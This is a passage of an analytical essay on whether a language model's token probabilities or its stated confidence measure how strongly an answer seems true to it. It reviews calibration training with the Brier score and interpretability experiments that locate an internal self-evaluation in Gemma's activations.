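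The argument needs two qualifications. First, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models answering directly were well calibrated over meanings, so for factual questions the text seems to match the world better than the banana example suggests. Second, a base model's "60%" is also a prediction of what a writer would put there, and it becomes a report about the coin only through later training. The case for stated confidence is therefore strongest for post-trained models, where the case for token probability is weakest.

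### Asking people how confident they are

Psychologists and experimental philosophers already measure the strength of people's intuitions by asking them how confident they are. Wright (2010), in *On intuitional stability*, used this method to answer skeptics who held that people cannot tell which of their intuitions are unstable. In two studies, participants read short stories in varying orders, said whether the main character knew something, and rated their confidence in each answer.

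One story was about a man who, without realizing it, has become a perfect judge of temperature. In the first study, 55% of participants said he knew the temperature when they had just read a clear case of someone not knowing something, compared with 40% after a clear case of knowledge and 26% after a story about a driver who sees the one real barn in an area full of fakes. In the second study, which used a different version of the story, 84% said he knew after the clear case of not knowing and 57% after the clear case of knowledge. Many other intuitions were stable, and Wright concluded that people are introspectively aware of this stability, so their confidence is some guide to which answers will hold. Larger experiments since then have mostly failed to reproduce the shifts in the temperature story. That weakens the test, which needs real shifts to show that confidence predicts them.

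*Intuitions and Experiments* (Nagel 2011) describes work by the psychologist Asher Koriat that would explain Wright's result. In a 1975 study, Koriat asked English speakers to guess the meanings of words in languages they didn't know, such as whether "tuun" means "deep" and "luk" means "shallow", or the reverse. They then rated each guess from 1 to 4 for "the unexplainable feeling that you may be correct", which is very close to rating how strongly the answer seems true. Answers rated 1 were right 53% of the time, and those rated 4, 66%.

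In a second study, confidence followed what most people would say, whether or not it was true. More confident answers were more accurate on word pairs that most people got right (80% against 70%), but less accurate on pairs that most people got wrong (24% against 34%).

In Koriat's explanation, the mind draws a small sample of considerations, answers with the majority, and feels more confident the larger the majority is. Suppose 75% of the available considerations favor one answer and someone draws seven. There is a 44.5% chance that at least six of the seven favor that answer, and about a 0.1% chance that at least six favor the other. A person who feels very confident would therefore probably give the same answer again, and so would other people who draw on similar considerations.

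A language model's semantic confidence is also the majority's share of a sample, but the sample is made up of whole answers. If Koriat is right about people, a model whose stated confidence reflected the consistency of its own answers would be doing something similar to what people do.

People's confidence isn't always a good guide to accuracy. Leach and Weick asked people to judge letter strings and profile pictures that followed a hidden rule. They found no sizable relation between confidence and performance, though their data could not rule one out. This is a bigger problem for using confidence to make forecasts than for using it to measure how strongly something seems true, because a strong intuition can be wrong. We accept people's reports largely because we assume they have a felt strength to report, but whether a model has one is disputed.

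### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, describes an early attempt to train a language model, GPT-3, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. The target for each answer was the model's average accuracy on problems of the same kind, so all problems of one kind had the same target, even if the model found some much harder than others.

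A different approach needs no target for confidence, only a record of whether each answer was right. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *r* be the stated confidence. The Brier score penalizes the model by $(r - y)^2$. If the answer has a chance *q* of being right, the average penalty is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = r^2 - 2qr + q = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term before it is zero only when *r* equals *q*. Reporting the true chance therefore gives the lowest average penalty. For a guess of heads on the biased coin, the average penalty is 0.24 for a report of 60%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.40 for 100%.

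Squaring the distance between *r* and *y* is essential because the unsquared distance would reward exaggeration. The average penalty would be 0.48 for an honest report of 60% but only 0.40 for a report of 100%.

The chance *q* depends on what the model can tell apart. If it can't distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, it gets the lowest penalty by stating its overall accuracy every time. Training therefore can't make stated confidence informative when the model has no information about which of its answers are correct.

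### A stated number comes from token probabilities

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score to the tokens that a model uses to state its confidence. The model answers a question and then starts to write its confidence as a percentage. At that point the program takes the logits of the tokens for 0 to 100 and applies softmax to them alone, which gives each figure *i* a probability $w_i$. The penalty is the Brier score of each figure, weighted by its probability:

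$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

By the derivation above, its average is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(\frac{i}{100} - q\right)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The average penalty is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the figure nearest to *q*. If *q* is 0.667, the model should always write "67". Spreading the probability around the right figure increases the penalty. When *q* is 0.6, a model that writes "50" half the time and "70" the other half has an average penalty of 0.25, although its reports average 60%. Always writing "60" would lower the penalty to 0.24.

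The two measures are not independent, because a stated number is drawn from token probabilities. They differ in which number counts as the model's confidence. Suppose a model, when asked how confident it is in an answer, gives the token "60" a probability of 0.98. A defender of stated confidence takes the 60 as the model's confidence in its answer, and the 0.98 as showing only how likely the model was to report that number.

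Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. On new questions from the same set, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.480 to 0.041. Averaged over five sets of questions, four of which were not used in training, it fell from 0.277 to 0.108. Qwen2.5 7B improved much less, from 0.378 to 0.287, and hardly at all on school math.

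Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the report together. One method, RLCR, gives a model 1 point for a right answer and then subtracts the Brier penalty. The average reward is

$$q - (r-q)^2 - q(1-q) = q^2 - (r-q)^2$$

The model gets the highest average score by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true chance that it is right. On the biased coin, "heads, 60%" scores 0.36 on average and "tails, 40%" scores 0.16. This puts Wagner and Abend's argument into practice, since the model can commit fully to heads without claiming that heads is certain.

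### Reports that cluster near the maximum

The main objection to stated confidence is that models without such training report high confidence in almost everything. Their figures vary too little to measure differences in how strongly something seems true.

Stated confidence is least reliable in small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, but only 57.2% of its answers were right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely better than guessing.

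Larger models tend to state their confidence more accurately. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chance of completing computer tasks from the description alone. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2, the largest model compared, overestimated its chances by 13 points on average, while two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On a harder set, every model's estimates fell, but by less than its success rate. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which small models were overconfident throughout, while larger ones were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones.

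Leading models of 2026 differ a lot in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98, but only about 82% of them were right. When the evidence was easy to find, Claude Fable 5's answers in the same range had an average confidence of 94.5, and 94.8% of them were right. When the evidence was buried, accuracy fell to 88.9%, but confidence fell only to 93.5.

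Stated confidence doesn't always cluster near the maximum. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on working out authors' ages, and their average confidence ranged from 62 to 88. Each model stayed close to its own usual level. Fable 5 averaged 67.7, and its confidence correlated only weakly with whether it was right (0.12). Three of the models were more confident when they were wrong. Fable 5's much lower figures here suggest that its stated confidence varies with the kind of task, even if it does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

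*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* also found that stated confidence varied too little. Its models stated 88% confidence on average, but on some of the easiest questions they were underconfident, stating 80.5% when their accuracy was 92.0%.

Stated confidence, like token probabilities, can be badly calibrated and still rank answers in a useful order. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a leading model choose open problems in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of solving each one. Its estimates for the 87 problems in the final count averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found 9. Still, it tended to give higher estimates to the problems it solved (AUROC 0.714). Many of the problems it rated highly but didn't solve were ones where it had a plausible way to simplify the conjecture but no full proof. A promising outline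 can also seem convincing to a mathematician, so this error is consistent with stated confidence measuring how strongly something seems true, though a general habit of optimism would produce it too.

Stated confidence may cluster partly because the model is asked for a number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of them when it had to pick a number, but in only 14% when it could answer in words. If a model can express doubt in words, its constant high numbers don't show that everything seems equally true to it.

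*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' confidence in the four options of a multiple-choice question added up to more than 100% on average. As with P(True), these numbers would be incoherent as credences but not as measures of how strongly each option seems true. But a simpler explanation is that models tend to write high numbers.

### Why a narrow range is hard to train away

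In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Shuoyuan Wang and colleagues show that clustering also hinders reinforcement learning. They sampled ten responses per question from three small reasoning models, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning samples responses and reinforces those with higher rewards, so it can't reinforce "60%" if the model never writes it, even when "60%" would have received a higher reward.

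Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes figure *i*, $u_i$ the average reward for writing it, and *J* the average reward over all figures. Training then changes the logit of figure *i* in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" 99 times in 100 and "60%" once. The average Brier penalty is 0.3625 for "95%" and 0.24 for "60%", so "60%" is better, but the push toward it is only about 0.0012. If the model wrote the two figures equally often, the push would be about 0.031, or about 25 times as large.

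Wang and colleagues saw the effect after training Qwen3 8B with RLCR. The model's accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier to a harder set of math problems, but its average stated confidence fell by only 9.7%.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the share of responses that are right and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40% of the responses are right, a right one gets a target of 0.70 and a wrong one 0.20, so the average across all 50 is still 0.40. They then pick equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model practices stating low confidence as often as high. The model learns what confidence to state from the wrong responses, but doesn't learn to imitate their reasoning.

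| Training of Qwen3 8B | Math: ECE | Math: AUROC | Other questions: ECE | Other questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Rewards for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Rewarding only correct answers did little to improve the confidence reports, which supports the view that honest reports need their own reward. CalibSFT also improved both measures when Wang and colleagues combined it with four other reinforcement learning methods. All the training was on math. On other kinds of questions, it lowered ECE by more than on math but raised AUROC by less, and CalibSFT alone made the ranking worse. The model had apparently learned to state lower confidence without learning which answers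 called for it.

### A strength already there, or a new habit

If training makes a model's stated confidence informative, it may do so by giving the model a way to express how strongly something already seemed true to it, or by teaching it to produce numbers that correspond to nothing in the original model.

Cacioli's experiment gives some support to the first possibility. Before any training, a probe on Gemma's activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.837, against 0.554 for the stated figures, so the activations contained information that was missing from the stated figures. Cacioli then sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of the ten were right. On new trivia questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose to 0.774. A control model, trained on the same targets shuffled among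 the questions, scored 0.501, so practice at writing varied numbers wasn't enough to produce the improvement. On MMLU, which the training did not include, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.535 to 0.616.

Other details of the experiment suggest instead that the model learned a new habit. After training, it wrote either 5% or 95% almost every time, which marked an answer as probably right or probably wrong but didn't show finer degrees of confidence. Most of the training targets were at these extremes because the model had usually got all ten answers right or all ten wrong. In an earlier attempt, Cacioli used only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and the model learned to write high figures even more often than before. The successful training also lowered accuracy on trivia from 57.2% to 49.7%, so it changed the model's answers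 as well as its stated confidence.

The results of Li and colleagues are easier to explain if the strength was already there. They trained their models only on percentages and then asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. The trained models still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the alternatives did, whereas a habit of writing particular numbers wouldn't carry over to words.

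A defender can add that people also have to learn how to report confidence. A child learns when to say "pretty sure", and a weather forecaster learns from feedback when to say there is a 70% chance of rain. We assume the forecaster had some sense of the weather before getting that feedback. On this view, training can supply the scale, as long as the order of the reports reflects differences that were already there.

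But the Brier score rewards accuracy, and a wrong answer can seem strongly true. For some word pairs, Koriat's participants felt more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. If they had trained on the Brier score and learned to recognize such pairs, they would have reported low confidence in those answers even when the answers felt right. Their reports would then have been better at predicting accuracy but worse at measuring how strongly each answer seemed true.

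The same could happen in a model. After training with ConfTuner, Llama's ECE on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, fell from 0.377 to 0.196. The misconceptions may have come to seem less true to the model, it may have learned to discount how true they seem, or it may simply have lowered its stated confidence on all questions. The drop in ECE is consistent with all three. To tell them apart, researchers would need to measure how strongly answers seemed true before the training, then check whether the trained model's stated confidence still follows that measure on questions where it is misleading.

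## The case for an internal evaluation behind both numbers

Researchers would have to look at a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text, to find out how strongly an answer seemed true to the model before training taught it what to report. Some researchers think they have found an evaluation of the answer there. On this view, that evaluation is the best candidate for how strongly the answer seems true to the model, and token probability and stated confidence are both imperfect reports of it.

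An internal evaluation behind both numbers would explain why they can disagree, since two poor measures of the same thing often do. Training could improve either number without changing the evaluation it measures. An internal evaluation would also explain why, in Cacioli's experiment, a probe on Gemma's activations (a simple statistical model trained to predict some quantity from them) separated right answers from wrong ones much better than Gemma's stated confidence did. The idea of a separate evaluation is older than language models, and neuroscientists have worked out what it predicts.

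### First-order and second-order confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare several accounts of how people judge their own decisions. Suppose someone watches a cloud of dots and has to say whether it is drifting left or right. Their brain receives a noisy signal *X*, centered on 1 if the dots are drifting right and −1 if they are drifting left. The person says "right" when *X* is positive.

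On a first-order account, the signal that determines the choice also determines the confidence. If both directions are equally common and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2X}}$$

A signal of 0.5 gives 73% confidence in "right", and a signal of 0 gives 50%. Since the person says "right" only when *X* is positive, their confidence in their own choice cannot fall below 50%. But people often know at once that they have pressed the wrong button, which should be impossible on this account.

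On a second-order account, confidence draws on another signal, related to the one behind the choice but not identical to it. Fleming and Daw compare this to judging someone else's decision. In the simplest case, the two signals have independent noise, again with a standard deviation of 1, and the person's choices are right 84% of the time. Suppose they say "right" but the other signal comes out at −1, which by itself gives only a 12% chance that the dots are moving right. Their having said "right" is also evidence, because they say it 84% of the time when the dots move right and 16% of the time when they move left. Multiplying the odds gives

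$$\frac{0.12}{0.88} \times \frac{0.84}{0.16} \approx 0.72$$

which is a confidence of about 42%. The person now thinks that they probably made a mistake.

The example also shows that a person's own choice can inform their confidence. Confidence ratings should therefore separate right answers from wrong ones better when people give them after deciding than before. Fleming and Daw discuss an anagram experiment that found this. Catching one's own errors doesn't by itself establish a second-order account, though, because people could also catch them if evidence kept accumulating in the original signal after the choice.

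On a first-order account, a language model's stated confidence is a report of the token probabilities that produced its answer. Those probabilities should then explain most of the variation in stated confidence, and altering the activations that produce the answer should change the confidence rating. On a second-order account, the model evaluates the answer once it is complete. An internal state after the answer should then predict the rating better than the token probabilities do, and the model should sometimes reject an answer it has just produced.

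### Finding the evaluation in Gemma

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these predictions in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly on the model Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions from TriviaQA. Their prompt gave a question, Gemma's earlier answer, and a line break. It then asked Gemma to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with a colon, after which Gemma would write its choice.

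Gemma represents each token by a long list of activations, which it updates in 62 layers. In each layer, a token can take in information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, but never from later ones, so the order of the text matters. The line break is itself a token, called a newline, so its activations are the same whatever text comes next. If they contain an evaluation of the answer, Gemma must have made that evaluation before processing the request for a rating. Alternatively, Gemma might compute its confidence only at the final colon, using information from the earlier question and answer.

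The first experiment used steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations to see how the output changes. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", and subtracted the average activations for the low-rated answers from the average for the high-rated ones. All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting vector couldn't just mark the difference between right and wrong. Adding the vector at the newline raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the information moves from the newline to the colon. Steering had no effect at the token right after the newline or at the colon just before the answer, where Gemma computes the probabilities for the answer's first token.

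They then tried patching, which tests whether the information at one position is enough to produce an effect. They hid the answer by replacing its tokens with averages from other questions, and Gemma's ratings fell to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the original layer 25 activations at the newline alone recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none.

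Ablation tests whether the model needs the information in the newline's activations. Kumaran and colleagues found that replacing these activations with an average over high-rated and low-rated answers partly disrupted Gemma's ratings, while the same replacement at the next token had no effect.

All of this would also happen if the newline stored only the answer, and Gemma worked out its confidence from that later. The swapping experiment tests this possibility by moving the newline's activations from one question to another of similar length. If Gemma had been confident about the receiving question and unsure about the donor, its stated confidence fell, even though the receiving question and its answer were still in the prompt. Swapping in the other direction raised it. These shifts went beyond the disruption caused by swaps between questions with the same level of confidence. If the newline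 held only the content of an answer, there would be no reason for the swaps to produce this pattern, so I think they are the paper's strongest evidence that Gemma evaluates its answers before anyone asks it to.

Finally, they traced the information's route by blocking attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking its attention to the newline changed about 21%. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

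The newline is only one route from the answer to the rating. In the longer prompt, cutting every later token off from the answer changed 70% of the ratings, and 40% still changed when the newline alone kept its access. The argument about timing also has a small gap, because the prompt begins by telling Gemma that it will see an answer it gave earlier, and this might itself lead Gemma to evaluate the answer. Still, we should want a counterpart to seemings to occur without a request for an evaluation, since a claim can strike someone as true without anyone asking how sure they are.

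Kumaran and colleagues repeated the work with a 0 to 100 scale, and with Gemma on math problems and MMLU. They also repeated it on TriviaQA with two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small 24B, the second of which reasons step by step. The newline mattered in all of these settings, though some tests showed this only partly or not at all. In Magistral, ablating the newline had no effect, apparently because the reasoning before the answer carried the same information. In Magistral and in Gemma on MMLU, the swaps mostly worked in one direction, raising low ratings, perhaps because nearly all the ratings were already high.

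### What the activations add to token probability

To compare the activations with token probability, Kumaran and colleagues took the log probability of each token in an answer and summarized these values in six ways, such as the average, the lowest, and the value for the first token. They then measured how much of the variance in stated confidence each source could explain. If a source explains 10% of the variance, predictions based on it have an average squared error 10% lower than always guessing the average rating would.

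The six summaries together explained 10.0%. The newline's activations explained 38%, which the main text presents as if it were their total. The appendix makes clear that it is the part unique to them:

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-probabilities}}$$

Together, the activations and log-probabilities explained about 48%, 38 points more than the log-probabilities alone. The figure depends on how one fits the probe. With a different penalty on large weights, the activations at the newline explained about 75% in total, compared with about 20% for those at the colon before the answer.

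Either way, this counts against the first-order account, because Gemma's stated confidence mostly reflects something other than how probable its answer was. But much of what the newline adds isn't information about which answers are right, since the average log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

Another, more general weakness of probes is that they can find information the model never uses. Kumaran and colleagues could also read Gemma's confidence from the token after the newline, where steering and patching had no effect. The 38% therefore needs the causal experiments to support it.

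### Catching its own mistakes

A second-order system should be able to reject its own answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. Gemma rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones.

Log-probability hardly predicted which mistakes Gemma would catch (AUROC 0.53). Stated confidence did better (0.70), and a probe on the newline did much better (0.96), even though the newline comes before the request to check the answer. Here too, patching the newline restored much of Gemma's ability to catch errors, about 74%, after the researchers had hidden the answer. Ablating the newline alone made no difference, but ablating the answer's last token in the early and middle layers badly disrupted that ability. In some middle layers, ablating both tokens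 did more damage than ablating the last token alone. The two tokens therefore seem to share some information there, but the newline can't fully make up for losing the answer's last token.

Log-probability was almost useless for predicting which errors Gemma caught. This is stronger evidence against a first-order system than the researchers' argument that such a system couldn't catch errors at all. They reason that Gemma always chose the most probable token, so a first-order system would always favor the answer it gave. But choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't guarantee the most probable answer overall, and a system that keeps gathering evidence after its choice can also catch errors.

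The probe's score on the newline correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma then leaned toward "yes" over "no", at 0.60 with Gemma's stated confidence, and at only 0.21 with the log-probability of the answer. The 0.91 is not very surprising, because the researchers had trained the probe to predict the yes-or-no response. But the figures suggest that this section's view needs qualifying. The probability of "yes", which the Minimal Assent Connection uses, does seem to reflect the internal evaluation, but the probability of the answer's own words reflects it very weakly at best.

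A close link between the evaluation and saying "yes" meets the condition that a strong seeming inclines a person to assent. But it also makes the evaluation look like belief rather than a seeming, and the two can differ. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the lines still seem unequal to someone who believes they are equal. One could test a model for a similar difference by telling it before the question that a tempting answer is wrong, then checking whether the evaluation at the newline stays high while the model says "no". If the evaluation fell along with the answer, it would be tracking belief.

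### Accuracy and confidence at right angles

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports less favorable evidence about stated confidence. Miao and Ungar studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on math, general knowledge, trivia and TruthfulQA. One prompt asked the model to solve a problem, and another asked it to rate, without attempting the problem, its chance of solving it. They trained one probe to predict the model's accuracy (the share of 50 attempts it got right) and another to predict its stated confidence.

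Both probes worked. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, they explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions. Each probe multiplies the activations by a list of weights and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction among the activations. For weights *w* and *v*, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(w, v) = \frac{w \cdot v}{\|w\|\,\|v\|}$$

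The cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This measure is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles, and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about how likely it is to be right but doesn't use it when it states its confidence.

They also tested a joint prompt, which asked the model for a confidence rating and a solution together. For this comparison, they used a simpler method to find the confidence direction, subtracting the average activations for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases. They found the accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but −0.63 under the joint prompt. They call this the "reasoning contamination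 effect" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem inflates the model's confidence.

I doubt that explanation. Under the joint prompt, the model had to give its rating before its solution, and Miao and Ungar report taking their activations from the end of the prompt. If so, the model hadn't yet written any reasoning that could contaminate them. The request for a solution may have changed the activations, but that's a different effect. The −0.63 should also be compared with the +0.26, not the 0.04, which comes from a different kind of direction.

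Steering worked in these models as well. Varying the steering strength moved Llama's average stated confidence on math from 18% to 86%. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how far to steer on each question, which cut Mistral's ECE on math from 0.351 to 0.033. This shows that the activations contain useful information about accuracy, but not that stated confidence was ever based on it, because the researchers linked the two themselves. They also built their steering vectors from prompts that told the model to be more or less cautious, so the vectors may partly capture obedience to such instructions.

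### Why orthogonal probes can still agree

Two probes can be orthogonal (at right angles) and still give nearly the same score on every question. Suppose one person predicts height from the length of the left leg, and another predicts it from the length of the right leg. Written as weights on (left leg, right leg), the two methods are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine between them is 0, but their predictions will be almost identical because each person's two legs are about the same length.

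The general rule is that for activations *x* with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the activations vary together, the covariance of the two scores is

$$\text{Cov}(w \cdot x,\; v \cdot x) = w^\top \Sigma\, v$$

The cosine doesn't depend on $\Sigma$, so a cosine of 0 guarantees uncorrelated scores only in special cases, such as when all the activations vary equally and independently. Activations in language models don't vary this way.

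*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* trained one probe to predict whether Gemma would accept its own trivia answers, and another to predict whether it would accept its own answers about how pairs of sentences are logically related. The cosine similarity between the probes was only 0.13. Yet the sentence-pair probe scored an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, not far below the trivia probe's own 0.986, while the trivia probe scored only 0.587 on sentence pairs. The same cosine was consistent with both good and poor transfer, so it gave very little information about either result.

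In an appendix, Miao and Ungar acknowledge the problem and run better tests. They repeatedly found the direction that best predicted stated confidence and removed it from the activations, until they had removed ten. In the leg example, this procedure would remove both legs. Afterwards, a probe could no longer predict stated confidence from the activations, but a probe for accuracy still explained 72% to 96% as much variance as before. The directions for one quantity alone explained at most 5.6% of the variance in the other. The largest correlation they could find between combinations of the two sets of directions was 0.40.

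So the signals overlap slightly. The appendix supports a weaker version of their conclusion: in the model and prompts they analyzed, most of the information about accuracy was separate from the information about stated confidence. The cosine of 0.04 is almost no additional evidence for this.

### Whether the two papers conflict

The two teams measured different things, although their conclusions appear to conflict. Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as the product of "automatic, sophisticated self-evaluation", while Miao and Ungar describe it as largely detached from the model's knowledge.

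| | Kumaran and colleagues | Miao and Ungar |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Magistral Small 24B | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B |
| What the model rates | An answer already in the prompt | Its chance of solving a problem it hasn't tried |
| Main activations | Just after the answer | End of the prompt, before any answer |
| Stated confidence compared with | Log-probability of the answer | Accuracy over 50 attempts |

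The difference in position probably matters most. In Gemma, none of the researchers' interventions on the activations just before the answer affected stated confidence, and the evaluation appeared only once the answer was complete. Miao and Ungar looked at the model before there was an answer to evaluate. On a second-order account, a model's confidence should be less informative at that stage, just as people's ratings are less informative before they decide. Predicting whether one will solve a problem is also a different task from judging a finished answer, and is closer to Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) than to their P(True).

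Size and training could also play a part. Gemma is more than three times as large as any model Miao and Ungar used. It had also been trained to follow instructions, while their detailed results on directions come from a base model. Both teams tested a version of Qwen2.5 7B, so it should be possible to run the accuracy analysis on that model at the newline. If accuracy and stated confidence were still mostly separate there, the two teams' findings would really conflict.

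Even without that test, the papers' results are awkward for this view, because in all of them the state that produces stated confidence isn't the model's best information about whether it is right. Log-probability predicted correctness slightly better for Gemma, and a separate signal in the activations predicted it much better for the smaller models. A defender of the view can accept this, since something can seem strongly true and still be false, but then needs another reason to think that the state concerns truth.

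### Truth or a good answer

Kumaran and colleagues describe the evaluation as one of "question-answer fit", which is different from truth. "A city in Australia" is a true but poor reply to a question about Australia's capital. "Sydney" is the right kind of answer, even though it is false. A seeming has a claim as its content, so an evaluation that rated "Sydney" highly only because it is a well-known Australian city would not be a seeming.

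The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in which Gemma checked wrong answers written by GPT-4o. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those unrelated to the question. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to the same set of questions. This shows that Gemma can evaluate answers it didn't produce, much as a claim can seem true or false to someone who hears it. But the answers that fit the question worst were also the most obviously false, so the results don't separate the effect of fit from the effect of truth. Separating them would require testing Gemma on true answers that fit the question badly, or on statements presented without a question.

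The state could also be a form of commitment. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by an answer than of whether the answer was right.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, raise a broader doubt. They gave Qwen2.5 14B 175 statements about values, such as that abortion should be legal, and found the direction along which its activations varied most. A statement's position along this direction correlated with whether the model supported it (0.892). They found almost the same direction for the truth of simple factual claims, such as that "a" comes before "b" in the alphabet (a correlation of 0.995), and for whether single words like "gain" and "loss" are positive or negative (0.964). Steering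 along the original direction changed the model's verdicts on facts, and the model often made up reasons to match. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" by writing that "i" comes before "h".

A defender of an internal evaluation can accept the overlap between values and facts. Someone who supports the statement that abortion should be legal accepts it as true, and moral claims can seem true just as factual ones can. The results for single words are harder to explain, since "gain" doesn't claim anything. The direction may represent saying yes to whatever the task asks, including whether a word is positive. Or it may represent approval in general, in which case a high value wouldn't mean that anything seemed true. These experiments concern a different direction from the one at Gemma's newline, and nobody has shown that the two are related.

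### One state or several

The view also requires a single internal state behind both numbers. If token probability and stated confidence come from different processes, there is no common strength for them to measure.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers the most direct support for a common source behind both numbers. In its experiment, activations at the last token before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in calibrated token probability. Once the researchers had the activations, knowing one number hardly helped them predict the other. They conclude that the activations contain a single representation of confidence and that each number reflects part of it.

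But the activations at one token consist of thousands of numbers, which can carry many separate signals, so being able to predict two things from them doesn't show that the two have a common cause. The two predictions in this experiment were largely independent of each other. Kumaran and colleagues also found that steering, patching and ablation at this same position in Gemma left stated confidence unchanged.

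Other results suggest that there are several internal states rather than one. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with signals from the models' behavior and activations, although those signals agreed moderately with each other. Stated confidence could still be a very inaccurate report of a single state, but with a correlation this low, that is hard to distinguish from not reporting the state at all.

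Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each active on only some inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B they found 700 features that were more active when the model's token probabilities were spread across the options, 255 that were more active when its answer was wrong, and 102 that responded to both. Suppressing one of the uncertainty features could lower accuracy by 10 points, while suppressing the features for wrong answers mostly had no effect. The categories aren't very stable, however. With a looser cutoff for uncertainty, only 7.5% of the features for wrong answers stayed in their group, and the mixed group became 4.6 times as large.

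The best evidence for a single state is that patching the same newline in Gemma partly restored both its ratings and its ability to check answers. This isn't decisive, because patching restores everything at that token. A better experiment would test whether the steering vector that raises Gemma's ratings also makes Gemma more likely to say "yes" when asked if the answer is true, by an amount that matches the change in the rating. If the ratings changed but the probability of "yes" didn't, the newline would hold at least two states, and a defender of the single-state view would have to say which one is the strength of the seeming.

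## The case that neither number is the strength of a seeming

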